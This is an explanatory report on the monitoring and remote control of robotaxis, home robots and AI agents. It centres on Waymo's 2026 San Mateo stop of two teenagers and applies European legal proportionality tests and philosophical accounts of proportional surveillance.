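# Proportionality and human agency in the monitoring and remote control of autonomous systems

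## How autonomous systems are monitored and controlled from a distance

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to complete a task, without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, but others include housework robots and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use browsers, files and accounts to carry out tasks. The company behind a system usually collects data on what it does, and often employs remote supervisors who watch it and can intervene. People disagree about how much of this monitoring and intervention they should accept, and about how they can keep control of their own affairs while it goes on. An incident in California in July 2026 raised both issues.

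### The San Mateo stop

On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-old boys were riding through San Mateo, south of San Francisco, in a driverless taxi run by Waymo. At about 2:10 p.m., a Waymo representative called the police and said that two intoxicated people were shooting out of the car, according to *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (Phan, 2026). Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna gave a fuller description in *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (KTVU, 2026). She said Waymo had reported a black firearm that the passengers raised and lowered, passed back and forth and hid from passers-by, and then a recoil.

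Someone at Waymo kept watching live and updated the officers. The company brought the car into a shopping centre car park, disabled it, and told the passengers that it was having trouble. Luna called this a "ruse" and said the officers needed time to get into position.

The police then made what they call a high-risk stop. About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out. Some had stun guns, they had a police dog with them, and the police department's video shows several approaching with guns drawn, according to 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking*. In the car they found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft gel beads. Someone had apparently painted over the gun, and the beads had injured no one. The police handed the boys to their parents without arresting them and asked Waymo for the cabin footage. Charges were still possible, depending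 on what the footage showed.

Reports conflict on whether the boys could have left the car. Luna told NPR that they "had every right to exit the vehicle" before the police came and did not do so, in a statement that *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) printed in full. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reported that she also told the Associated Press they were "not locked in". But *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, from the radio station 97.1 The River, cites the television station KNTV as reporting that Waymo locked the doors. The police statement is probably the better evidence, since officers were there and Luna repeated it, though the police also had an interest in its being true. Even with the doors unlocked, a passenger who believes that a car has a fault will often wait for it to start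 again, and the ruse depended on that.

It is not clear how Waymo learned of the boys' behaviour. The police said that the company's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, but Luna also told Phan that she was not sure how the company had found out. Software may have flagged the cabin video, an employee may already have been watching, or someone on the pavement may have complained, and each explanation would imply a very different amount of routine monitoring. It is also unclear whether Waymo decided to stop the car itself or the police asked it to. Luna spoke of the company disabling the car "for us", which fits either. Waymo declined to comment to KTVU and did not answer Ding's questions about how it learned of the behaviour and whether it told the boys that it was pulling the car over.

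It is also unclear who ordered the ride. This issue was already sensitive because California's utilities regulator had asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars, as The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) reported.

### Ways of watching and ways of intervening

Monitoring means collecting information about what a system does, live or from records. In a robotaxi, this information has four main sources, and the San Mateo case depended mostly on one of them, the cabin cameras. Under the privacy policy that Waymo (2026) updated on 25 August, the company records video inside the car during trips, but records audio only when a rider calls support or switches on the microphones. The Next Web reports that the cameras are routinely used to check for unbuckled seat belts, smoking, lost items and cleanliness. Staff may open live video in "more urgent circumstances",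 a phrase Waymo's published policy leaves them to interpret.

A driverless car needs outward-facing cameras to drive, but their footage has other uses. Neuman recalls that police in Los Angeles used video from a passing Waymo in a 2025 hit-and-run inquiry. Telemetry is the stream of measurements a machine sends about itself, such as its position, speed and faults. An activity log is the stored record of what the system did and who told it to do so. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless lorry company starts recording as soon as a remote worker opens its assistance software and ties the recording to that worker's user identification, so the log covers the supervisor as well as the lorry.

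The mildest form of remote control is remote assistance, in which a person sends advice or confirmation to a system that continues to steer itself. If a car's software cannot interpret a road closure, for example, it sends a request to a person, then decides whether to use the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 such assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and stresses that they do not continuously watch any vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, challenges the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant supplied wrong information.

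The San Mateo stop does not look like remote assistance, because someone watched a particular ride and the car went where the company wanted it. This need not contradict Waymo's account, since the company also has an Event Response Team that deals with emergency services and separate support staff who can open live video. But anyone who knew only Waymo's description of remote assistance would have badly underestimated what the company can do to a ride in progress.

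The San Mateo intervention was an override, meaning any command from outside that replaces the system's own choice. Overrides vary in strength. A stop command halts the system or prevents it from continuing. In a milder case than San Mateo, reported by InsideEVs, five friends squeezed into a Waymo on Halloween, the car pulled over, and a company representative told them through the speaker to adjust the number of passengers.

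Exclusion means keeping a system out of an area or ordering it to leave. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a manufacturer a geofencing message, which marks out an area on the map. The manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, according to CalMatters' summary of the statute. Waymo called the San Mateo police five days after the power took effect.

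Remote driving is the strongest form of remote control because a distant person directs the vehicle's movement. Aurora's system does not permit it, but Tesla's does as a last resort. In a letter to Senator Markey, released together with Interiano's, Tesla said its operators may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. They can also lock and unlock the doors, so the disagreement about the San Mateo doors concerns a power that at least one company's staff have.

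The same forms of monitoring and control exist outside cars. The home robot and the AI agent below are hypothetical, but each entry describes an ordinary use of the technique.

| Form | Car | Home robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras on the user | Video of the cabin during a trip | Video of the kitchen while the robot clears the table | Recording of the screen on which the user and the agent work |
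| Cameras on others | Video of the street | Video of a visitor at the front door | Copies of emails that other people sent to the user |
| Telemetry | Position, speed and faults | Battery level, position and motor load | Number of actions, errors and money spent |
| Activity log | Record of each remote worker's session | List of rooms entered and objects moved | List of files opened and messages sent |
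| Remote assistance | A person suggests a way round a road closure | A person confirms that an object is a toy and not rubbish | A person approves a purchase that the agent proposes |
| Stop command | The company disables the car in a car park | The manufacturer cuts power to the arms | The provider ends the session and cancels the agent's passwords |
| Exclusion from an area | The fleet leaves the streets around a fire | The owner marks the bedroom as off limits | An administrator blocks a folder or a website |
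| Remote driving | An operator moves a stranded car at low speed | An operator moves the arms from a headset | A person takes over the browser and does the clicking |

### Whose privacy and whose control

Very little in that table concerns only the machine. The exceptions are the position of an empty car and perhaps battery levels and motor loads. Once someone is aboard, the car's position is also theirs, and a camera used to check for litter also shows who is sitting next to whom. For an AI agent, data about the machine and data about people overlap almost completely, because a full record of its work on someone's inbox is largely a record of their correspondence. A company that monitors its machine will therefore nearly always learn what people are doing, even if it has no interest in them.

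An affected person is anyone whose privacy or freedom the monitoring or override affects, and the intrusion is the degree to which it enters their private life or interferes with what they are doing. Passengers have the most at stake. As the ethicist Irina Raicu told Neuman, they can lose privacy in a place that feels private because nobody else is in it. They can also lose their say over where they are going. The two boys were also at risk of being shot, since armed officers were expecting a firearm.

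Monitoring and remote control can affect users who are not present. The person who holds the account or gave the agent its task leaves a history of trips or requests, and the task may be stopped halfway. Under Waymo's policy, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can see the teenager's trips live, which reassures the parent but reduces the teenager's privacy.

Household and company owners face different risks. A household that buys a robot risks losing control of its own property, inside its own home, if the manufacturer keeps the power to stop or steer it. A robotaxi's owner is normally a company, which risks losing the car. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman interviewed, imagines a robotaxi returning with its cushions slashed, and compares the cabin camera to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror. The comparison is fair as far as watching the passenger goes, but the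 camera also leaves a recording that the police can request.

Bystanders have not consented to being monitored. In the United Kingdom they can ask to see footage of themselves or have it erased, but Waymo's request form requires a precise place, date and time, and those who ask for access receive a blurred clip of about 30 seconds. Someone who did not notice the car at the time is unlikely to be able to complete the form. Yet bystanders also have the most to lose from too little control, whether they are in the path of a pellet or waiting for an ambulance.

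Monitoring also affects workers. A cleaner in a house with a robot appears on its cameras, and an employee's messages pass through a colleague's AI agent. Remote supervisors are closely watched too. Aurora's supervisors work 12-hour shifts in recorded sessions, and their performance is measured. If something goes wrong, remote supervisors may also lose their jobs or reputations over a decision that took seconds.

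With so many people involved, "keeping humans in control" is an incomplete description of any override unless it specifies which humans. In San Mateo, the stop gave Waymo and the police control over a situation they took to be dangerous, but the passengers lost their ride and were not told the truth about why it had ended. In Austin, Texas, a few months earlier, a driverless car on its way to collect a rider stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance going to a mass shooting. A police officer had to get out and talk to the company through the car's speaker, and the car drove off only after at least a minute, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The people at the scene had too little control, and moving the car gave some back to them. The rider presumably lost some control too, by having to wait longer, but the ambulance's passage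 mattered more. California's new rules address such cases by requiring a two-way voice link, on which companies must respond within 30 seconds, and access to a manual override for emergency crews, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Four demands, and a first attempt to join them

Proportionality requires that a measure's harm not be excessive compared with its benefit. In the San Mateo case, this means weighing the live video, the diverted ride and the armed stop against the apparent danger of a gun going off in a moving car.

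Human agency is people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions, including decisions about the machines that serve or affect them. Preserving it means monitoring or overriding a system in ways that leave those people as able as possible to understand what is happening, to object, and to continue what they were doing.

Accountability requires an identifiable party to explain what happened, answer for it and put it right. To do this, that party needs records, which are often about people.

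Safety means preventing harm, whether from the machine itself or from how someone uses it. Early detection and a quick stop help prevent harm, but proportionality and human agency are reasons to question both.

Germany made an early official attempt to satisfy all of these together. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) proposed 20 rules for automated road traffic. The federal transport minister had appointed the commission, which first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Several of its 14 members were professors of law, philosophy or business ethics. The others included two people from the car industry (a board member of Daimler and Volkswagen's head of research and development), the president of the country's largest motoring club, the director of the federation of consumer organisations, a former federal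 public prosecutor and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The federal data protection office had no seat, although one of its officials addressed the commission in January 2017 and a professor of internet law led the working group on data.

The 20 rules, which fit on four pages, make a net reduction in harm a condition for licensing automated vehicles, move accountability from the driver towards manufacturers, operators and public authorities, and give road users a say over their data. The commission also expressed doubt about any central control of traffic that cannot rule out total surveillance. The rules therefore cover all four demands, but the commission did not work out a procedure for cases where they conflict.

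The commission's rules were not binding, because it was asked to develop ethical guidelines, which become enforceable only when a legislature or regulator adopts them. The wording does not reflect this consistently. Some rules call a practice "ethically questionable" or a measure "desirable", but another calls a distinction "strictly prohibited", although the commission had no power to prohibit it. The rules also leave decisions about a vehicle's data to its keeper and its users, which is workable when a family owns the car. In a robotaxi, however, the keeper is the company and the user is the passenger, and the two can want opposite things, as they did in San Mateo.

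## The test of proportionality, step by step

European courts already had a procedure for the kind of conflict that the German commission left unresolved. Prussian administrative courts developed it in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later used it to review statutes, and courts across Europe now apply some version of it when a public authority restricts a right such as privacy.

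In the Bank Mellat case of 2013, the UK Supreme Court reduced the test to four questions (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2013): whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. European Union law first requires the measure to have a basis in law. EDPS (2019), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidelines for EU lawmakers, puts the steps in a fixed order. A measure that fails one step is unlawful, so there is no need to examine the next. At every step, whoever wants to restrict the right bears the burden of proof.

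### The five steps

A court first checks whether the measure has a basis in law. The authority must point to a published rule that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use it. For secret surveillance, the law must state the circumstances and conditions in which officials may use it, but suspects need not be able to predict when someone will watch them, since that would make the surveillance unworkable. In *Benedik v. Slovenia*, the police had obtained the identity of the subscriber behind an internet address. The European Court of Human Rights found that the law they relied on was unclear and lacked sufficient safeguards, so it did not consider whether the police had a good reason.

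EU courts also check at this early stage that the measure leaves the core of the right intact. The EU Court of Justice has held that giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises that core, so no benefit can justify it.

The authority must then name a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights. It has to describe the aim in enough detail for a court to judge whether the measure is necessary to achieve it. A measure fails this step if the stated aim is not the real one, or if the aim is so broad that almost any measure would serve it.

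A measure is suitable if it advances the aim at all. The authority needs evidence that the measure is connected to the aim, but not proof that it will always succeed. Surveillance is unsuitable if it could go exactly to plan and still not answer the question that prompted it.

Necessity means that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim about as well. The authority must show which alternatives it considered and why they would fall short. The EU's Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications, failed this test in 2014 because the Court of Justice found that it lacked clear and precise rules to limit the interference to what was strictly necessary.

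The last step is the balance, or proportionality in the strict sense. Even the mildest effective measure may do more harm than its aim justifies, so the authority must show that its measure does not. France failed to show this in *M.K. v. France*, where the state had kept the fingerprints of people suspected but not convicted of offences. If a measure fails this step, the EDPS advises lawmakers to look for safeguards that would reduce the harm, and then decide again.

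### Why necessity and balance are separate

Many writers, and often the EU Court of Justice, use "proportionality" for both of the last two steps. The philosopher Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, calls this the broad sense and uses an example to distinguish it from a narrow one. A superstitious man is trying to kill you, and you know he will stop if you say "abracadabra" three times. Killing him would be proportionate in the narrow sense, since your life is at stake, but it would not be necessary.

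An authority whose measure is unnecessary should switch to the milder alternative and can still pursue its aim. If the measure fails the balance, there may be no alternative, and the authority has to accept achieving less. Because the remedies differ, this report uses "proportionality" from here on to mean the balance alone, except when discussing the whole legal test.

Macnish also counts a response as disproportionate if it is too weak, such as watching a suspected bomber only through ordinary street cameras. In the legal test, such a response fails the suitability step.

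### A school place in Poole

In early 2008, Poole Borough Council in southern England suspected a mother, Jenny Paton, of giving a false address to get a child into an oversubscribed school. The family owned two properties, one inside the school's catchment area and one outside. Two members of the public had phoned to complain that the family did not live at the one inside, and one said Paton had boasted about the trick. The council's head of legal services authorised covert surveillance of both parents and their three children, who were between 3 and 10 years old.

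Accounts of the case often exaggerate it slightly. Macnish describes a two-week operation that involved following the family when they left the house. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the surveillance ran from 10 February to 3 March, or 22 days including its last weekend. An education officer visited both properties daily, usually just driving past. He sometimes watched from a parked car, and he followed Paton's car once, along ten roads to a school. He never used a camera, but the family still won the case.

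The council failed first on its aim. The law allowed this kind of surveillance to prevent or detect crime, and the council argued that a false address might be fraud. But the tribunal found that the council's real purpose was to check where the family lived and withhold the school place if the address was false.

On necessity, the tribunal found that the council had not considered whether it needed to watch the children to detect an offence by their mother, or whether something other than covert surveillance would be enough. It had not visited either property openly or invited the parents to an interview.

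The surveillance was also disproportionate, mainly because it targeted three young children whom nobody suspected of anything. The tribunal declined to treat the council's failure to consider visits and interviews as enough to make the surveillance disproportionate, so in this respect it kept necessity separate from balance. Macnish adds that the same surveillance would almost certainly have been proportionate if the council had reasonably suspected the family of planning a major terrorist attack.

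The tribunal did not treat suitability as a separate step, but its findings show that the surveillance clearly failed it. The child's eligibility depended on where the family lived on 11 January, a month before the surveillance began. In three weeks of surveillance, the officer saw the car at the catchment address only once and concluded that the family lived at the other property, where Paton also ran a mail order business. But the council eventually accepted that the family had been living in the catchment area on 11 January, and the child got the place.

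### A code for officials and a stricter standard

Britain's current *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* requires officials who want to watch someone covertly to weigh the size of the operation against the gravity of the suspected crime or harm, and to explain how their methods will cause the least possible intrusion. They must also judge whether the operation is a reasonable way of getting the information, and give evidence of what other methods they considered and why they rejected them. Most of these requirements are tests of necessity, although the code does not label them that way.

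The code also says that a serious offence does not by itself make surveillance proportionate, and that an offence may be too minor to justify any covert technique. Applicants must make reasonable efforts to include information that weakens their own case. They must also apply the proportionality test to intrusion into the private lives of people who are not targets, which the code calls collateral intrusion. In one of the code's examples, officials suspect a man of repeatedly damaging a shop after a dispute with the owner. Following him would expose his daily routine, whereas openly watching the shop would probably be enough.

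Campaigners have asked for a stricter test. Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International led the drafting of the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), which are not law but have been endorsed by more than 400 organisations. Under these principles, a state may monitor communications only if it is the only way to achieve a legitimate aim, or the way least likely to infringe human rights.

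In a criminal investigation, the state must also satisfy an independent judicial authority on five points:

- There is a high probability that someone has committed or will commit a serious crime.
- The information sought would provide evidence of it.
- Investigators have exhausted the less invasive techniques available.
- They will confine themselves to relevant information and promptly destroy or return the rest.
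- Only the specified authority will use the information, and only for the purpose it gave.

Poole intercepted no communications, but its operation would probably have failed the first of these conditions, because giving a false address on a school form is not a serious crime. If the surveillance exposes nobody to prosecution or similar harm, the state must have considered less invasive techniques but need not have exhausted them. Officials may seek authorisation afterwards if someone's life is in imminent danger, but not merely because a suspect might flee or destroy evidence.

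Under the principles, states should also never require service providers to collect or retain data in advance in case it proves useful. This rule matters for cars that film everyone who rides in them.

### Cameras inside a robotaxi

A robotaxi company could choose among four designs. It could make no recordings of passengers. It could let staff open a live view only when a passenger asks for help, much as the former operator Cruise did during support calls, according to its *Cameras inside the car for safety and support*. It could save a short clip when an event such as a crash or a blow to a window triggers the system. Or it could record every ride continuously in a form that identifies the passengers.

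The table shows the first step at which each design fails. It assumes that the company has a legal basis and has told passengers clearly what it does.

| Design | Rescuing a passenger | Preventing damage | Helping the police with unrelated crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording of passengers | Fails suitability if the passenger cannot call | Passes in most cases, with photographs of the empty cabin | Fails suitability |
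| Live view only on request | Passes if the passenger can ask for help | Fails suitability | Fails suitability |
| Clips saved after a trigger | The alert passes; keeping the clip usually fails necessity | Passes where photographs cannot show who did it | Fails suitability, except by luck |
| Continuous identifiable recording | Fails necessity | Fails necessity | Fails on the aim if that is open-ended, and otherwise on balance |

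Rescue depends on someone seeing the problem in time. A passenger who feels ill or threatened can call for a live view, but one who has lost consciousness cannot, so the company has a good case for letting an alert open the camera too, for instance when a passenger neither gets out at the destination nor answers the speaker. A recording that nobody watches until the next day comes too late for a rescue, so the company could drop continuous recording without making passengers any less safe.

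Schneier's comparison with a rear-view mirror supports using a live view to prevent damage, but not a recording, because a mirror stores no images. To find out who slashed the cushions, the company could photograph the empty cabin after each ride. This is milder than recording the ride, and it would link any damage to a booking without showing passengers. Triggered clips would help only in the remaining cases, such as a dispute over which of several passengers held the knife.

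Photographs of an empty cabin would also be enough to check cleanliness and find lost items. But a 2024 version of Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* lists another purpose, to "improve products and services", that is too broad to test. Almost any footage might improve some product, so a court could not say what footage was necessary for that purpose.

The third aim, helping the police with unrelated crimes, differs from San Mateo, where the suspected crime was happening in the car. Here the police might want to know whether a burglary suspect took a robotaxi home last Tuesday. Only continuous recording would be much use for that. It might pass the necessity step, because nothing milder would preserve evidence of crimes that nobody yet knows about. But it fails the balancing step, because the company would film every passenger on every ride to help with a very small number of cases. Alessandro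 Acquisti, who studies information technology at MIT, gave Neuman a similar warning. He said that privacy problems arise if companies use legal or ethical duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data for unspecified future purposes". Collecting data for unspecified purposes also fails the second step, because nobody can assess an aim that hasn't been specified.

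The police could instead ask the company to open the live view on a particular passenger. For public cameras, the British code distinguishes watching a particular person from ordinary filming. If officers secretly use a town's visible street cameras to track one suspect, they should consider getting the authorisation they would need to follow him in person. The code makes an exception for an immediate response to events, which would probably cover a report of gunfire from a moving car.

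In 2009 Southampton City Council decided to require a camera in every taxi it licensed, continuously recording pictures and sound. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ordered the council to stop recording sound, and a tribunal upheld the order in February 2013. In *Application of the DPA to surveillance activities*, Milford (2013) calls this the first tribunal decision to apply the Data Protection Act to surveillance. A spokesman for the regulator told Local Government Lawyer that recording conversations 24 hours a day, even when the taxi was not in use, was "disproportionate to the problem it is trying to address".

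The ruling only partly supports the verdicts in the table, because it concerned sound, not pictures. According to Out-Law News, the regulator's general advice is that taxis should record images only where this is clearly justifiable, and sound only on very rare occasions, such as when there have been many serious incidents and a specific threat triggers the recording. Waymo's policy on microphones is much closer to that advice than its policy on cabin cameras is.

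### Companies and states

The test developed as a restraint on governments. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on which the Poole family relied, forbids unjustified interference "by a public authority". The 2013 principles set out only the obligations of states, although their preamble gives companies an equal responsibility to respect human rights.

European data protection law nevertheless applies much of the test to companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private firms as well as public bodies. Its preamble requires data protection to be balanced against other fundamental rights "in accordance with the principle of proportionality". A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, must specify its purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. If it relies on its own legitimate interest, such as protecting its cars, it must also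 show that the passengers' interests do not override it. These requirements match the steps of the proportionality test, though they have different names. A robotaxi company in Berlin would therefore have to answer nearly every question that Poole's council faced, but it would answer to a data protection regulator first.

No general test of this kind binds companies in the United States. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not normally apply to a company that films the inside of its own car. But a company can become the government's agent if it searches or seizes something at the request of the police. Whether Waymo or the police decided to stop the San Mateo car could therefore matter legally.

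Statutes fill some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. This is a balancing test, but a privacy harm may not easily satisfy it. California's consumer privacy act is closer to the European approach because it requires large companies to keep their collection and use of personal information "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose. Waymo is therefore already subject to a version of the proportionality test in its home state.

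### Is balancing too vague?

Sceptics doubt that the proportionality test restrains anyone. The political theorist Michael Walzer wrote of proportionality in war that the rule "often has no inhibitory effects at all", and the theologian Oliver O'Donovan describes the concept as elastic. Macnish, who discusses both, replies to Walzer that murderers ignore the rule against murder too, and nobody proposes to abandon it. This reply is not very convincing, because murderers usually know that they are breaking the rule, whereas an official who applies a vague standard can break it in good faith.

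Macnish has a better reply to the charge that proportionality is too elastic, and he takes it from O'Donovan himself. A concept can have an uncertain boundary and still have clear cases on either side of it. The total surveillance in Orwell's *1984* is disproportionate whatever the threat, while police who listen to the calls of a gang leader strongly suspected of ordering several murders are acting proportionately. Similarly, for robotaxis, recording every passenger's conversation to find lost umbrellas is excessive, but opening a camera feed because a passenger has called for help is proportionate.

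Clear cases do not settle the ones in between, and Poole shows that a written requirement of proportionality does little by itself. The statute already required the official to believe that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate, and the application form had a box for each. In the box on proportionality, the applicant wrote that surveillance was "unlikely to be intrusive", and the official signed. When an independent tribunal examined the same reasons, it did not need to do any delicate weighing, because the council had investigated the wrong dates, overlooked the alternatives and given no thought to the children. An outsider can check for such errors, and most of them concern steps that come before the balancing.

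When the balancing keeps leading to the same result, an authority can also make that result a rule, which leaves less to judgement. Poole did this before the tribunal heard the case. In October 2008 a council committee recommended that staff stop using surveillance in school admissions altogether, and the council's cabinet agreed.

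## Which benefits and harms of surveillance count

The last step of the test, balancing, requires a list of the benefits and harms to weigh. A robotaxi company could cite benefits such as a passenger helped during a seizure, a vandal caught, cheaper insurance, or software that engineers improved using the extra footage. Philosophers disagree about whether all such benefits should count, and about whether harm to a suspect weighs as much as harm to someone who has done nothing wrong.

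### Benefits that justify and benefits that don't

Macnish models his account on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's work on war. Just war theory separates the decision to go to war from the conduct of the fighting, and Macnish likewise separates the decision to use surveillance from the choice of method. A town's crime rate may justify street cameras but not a tap on every phone. His test case is Datong, a system reportedly used by London's Metropolitan Police that can imitate a mobile phone network, intercept calls and shut off phones across an area. He finds Datong proportionate against terrorists about to attack and clearly disproportionate against shoplifters. He is unsure about using it against rioters, although he thinks some form of surveillance is justified against them.

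Hurka counts only some of a war's benefits when judging whether it is proportionate. The Second World War helped to revive the American economy after the Depression, but he doesn't count the revival because no country may go to war for that purpose. Macnish sorts the benefits of surveillance in the same way. A sufficient benefit can justify surveillance by itself, a contributory benefit adds weight only when there is a sufficient one, and a peripheral benefit never counts. In the Poole case, he treats catching parents who cheat as sufficient, deterring other parents as contributory, and providing work for the council's investigators as peripheral. If every benefit counted, he argues, so would the pleasure of a voyeur behind the camera, and enough of it could justify the surveillance.

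Macnish is also wary of counting crimes that surveillance might happen to uncover. A burglar could turn out to be a terrorist, but if officials may count that possibility without evidence, they can justify watching almost anyone. A company that records every ride in case the footage one day helps solve a crime relies on this kind of benefit.

Unlike with benefits, Macnish counts every reasonably foreseeable harm, however distant, including the possibility that children who grow up under school cameras will never question them. He lists 12 kinds of harm, among them loss of privacy, discrimination, loss of trust and abuse of power, and treats intrusiveness as what connects them. Harms become more likely and more serious as a method collects more information or more intimate information. Time cards at work are slightly intrusive, workplace cameras are more so, and cameras in workplace toilets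 are far more so. Recording what people say is usually more intrusive than recording whom they called and for how long.

Macnish gives some harms less weight. If a woman is building a bomb at home, her privacy still matters, but less than it would if she had given the police no reason to listen to her calls. He does the same even for harm to a scientist who builds a bomb because terrorists are holding his children hostage.

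His final premise is that surveillance should be presumed disproportionate when nobody can tell whether its benefits outweigh its harms, though he accepts that this is controversial.

### Counting everything against the right baseline

Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, drops the restrictions on benefits. He holds that surveillance is proportionate if the good it brings about at least equals the bad. He counts the effects of the watching itself, such as the watcher's time or the stress of a drone humming overhead, as well as what people do with the information and how they change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Wrong information can do harm. In San Mateo, whoever was watching was apparently right about the alcohol but mistook a toy for a firearm.

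Thomsen needs a baseline to determine what surveillance "brings about". He imagines a city where the police respond to riots by installing cameras, and crime then falls moderately. The police do not know that the public mood was already improving and that resentment of the cameras slowed the improvement. Crime would have fallen further without the cameras, so comparing crime before and after would make the cameras seem beneficial when they did harm. The right baseline is therefore the counterfactual in which the authority acted so that there was no surveillance. A robotaxi company that finds fewer slashed seats after installing cameras would need to know what happened over the same months in similar cars without cameras to judge their effect.

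Thomsen has several objections to the idea of peripheral benefits. Macnish admits that he has no principle for sorting benefits into the three groups and relies on judgement in each case. Economic growth may seem to be no reason for war only because it is far too weak a reason to justify one. Thomsen imagines a poor country that could justifiably fight a humanitarian war against either of two other countries, but not both. One of the wars would also open trade routes and lift the poor country's people out of poverty, without making anyone else worse off. This benefit seems a good reason to choose that war, but it could not be a reason if it counted for nothing.

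He also finds it inconsistent to filter benefits but not harms. Suppose an act of surveillance is just barely disproportionate but would save someone's life as a peripheral benefit. The person's survival then does not count in favour of watching, yet their death counts against not watching. The weight given to the same life therefore depends on which option the watcher considers first.

Thomsen points out that one can deny that the voyeur's pleasure has any value, but he doubts that all private enjoyment of watching is worthless. His example is a lonely woman, estranged from her children, who secretly watches her grandchildren in a park once a month. She may be wrong to do it, but it is hard to believe that her joy makes no moral difference.

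The example of the two wars is convincing, and it suggests that a peripheral benefit can at least decide between measures that are already justified. The inconsistency is less damaging, because Macnish is unlikely to call saving a life peripheral. Excluding peripheral benefits also has a practical use, because a company can nearly always find some commercial value in footage. On Thomsen's account that value counts, so critics of the filming would have to show that it is small compared with the privacy of everyone filmed, whereas on Macnish's account they could probably dismiss it at once.

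Thomsen also rejects the presumption against surveillance in unclear cases, since the benefits at stake are as real as the harms. This is a fair challenge, but his supporting example is weaker. He describes a health monitor that someone agrees to wear, which certainly does no harm but has uncertain benefits. Thomsen says that Macnish would have to call it disproportionate, but Macnish expressly exempts surveillance that does no harm. Thomsen (2020) makes the same exemption in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*.

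In that later paper, written during the coronavirus pandemic, Thomsen asks whether an emergency should relax the standard. He supposes that benefits must normally be twice the harms, but only one and a half times the harms once a threat reaches a size of 100. Surveillance that averts a threat of 99 and causes harm of 50 would then be forbidden, while surveillance that averts a threat of 100 and causes harm of 66 would be allowed. People left unprotected in the first case could reasonably complain, because protecting them would have caused less harm and averted a threat almost as large. He concludes that an emergency makes the benefits larger but does not change how they should be weighed.

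### Liability to intrusion

People are liable to an intrusion if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right to complain of it. Macnish's discount for the bomb-maker depends on something like this, but he doesn't explain in detail how a person becomes liable. *Out of Proportion* (Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen 2020) makes that question central, starting from a distinction that the philosopher Jeff McMahan draws in the ethics of war. Harming a liable person is justified up to the amount they are liable to. Anyone else keeps their full right against harm, so harming them is justified only as the lesser evil.

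Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen attribute to the philosopher Nathan the view that people can become liable to surveillance by giving the police good reason to suspect them. If an artist dresses as a robber and walks out of a bank with a bag of her own money, the police do not wrong her by treating her as a suspect. They reply with the case of Mary, a researcher who often visits extremist websites because she wants to prevent terrorism. Mary may look just as suspicious as the artist, but her reasons are good, and they find it implausible that surveillance wouldn't wrong her. They therefore prefer McMahan's view that liability requires involvement in an actual unjust threat. On either view, almost nobody caught up in mass surveillance is liable.

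They then ask whether the watcher intends the intrusion. Suppose the police read the messages of a suspect's innocent wife to find out where he is. In another case, an undercover officer befriends a suspect and unavoidably learns about the private lives of the suspect's friends. Neither the wife nor the friends are liable, but the police set out to intrude only on the wife. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that intruding on her needs a stronger justification, and they propose a stricter test for such cases:

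*benefits ÷ (N × harms) ≥ c*

Here *c* is the ratio of benefits to harms that an unintended intrusion on innocent people would need, and *N* is how many times worse an intrusion is when it is intended. If *c* is 1 and *N* is 5, the benefits of deliberately intruding on innocent people must be at least five times the harm that the same intrusion would do as a side effect.

They argue that *N* is large, without putting a figure on it. They note that many people accept that bombing a munitions factory may be permissible even if it will foreseeably kill some civilians, while hardly anyone accepts killing civilians on purpose to frighten an enemy into surrender. They see no reason why surveillance should be different. They conclude that PRISM and TEMPORA, the American and British programmes for collecting electronic communications that Edward Snowden exposed, appear to fail the test. They also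 doubt the benefits of such programmes, citing a deputy director of the US National Security Agency who said that its bulk collection of phone records might, on its own, have disrupted "at most, one plot". They allow that mass surveillance could be proportionate in an extreme emergency.

The argument for a large *N* depends heavily on the comparison with killing. Airport staff deliberately search travellers whom nobody suspects, and most travellers accept this for a modest gain in safety. *N* may therefore be large for grave harms and much smaller for minor ones. It still seems to be above 1, because pointing a camera at passengers to learn what they do requires a better reason than happening to catch them in the background.

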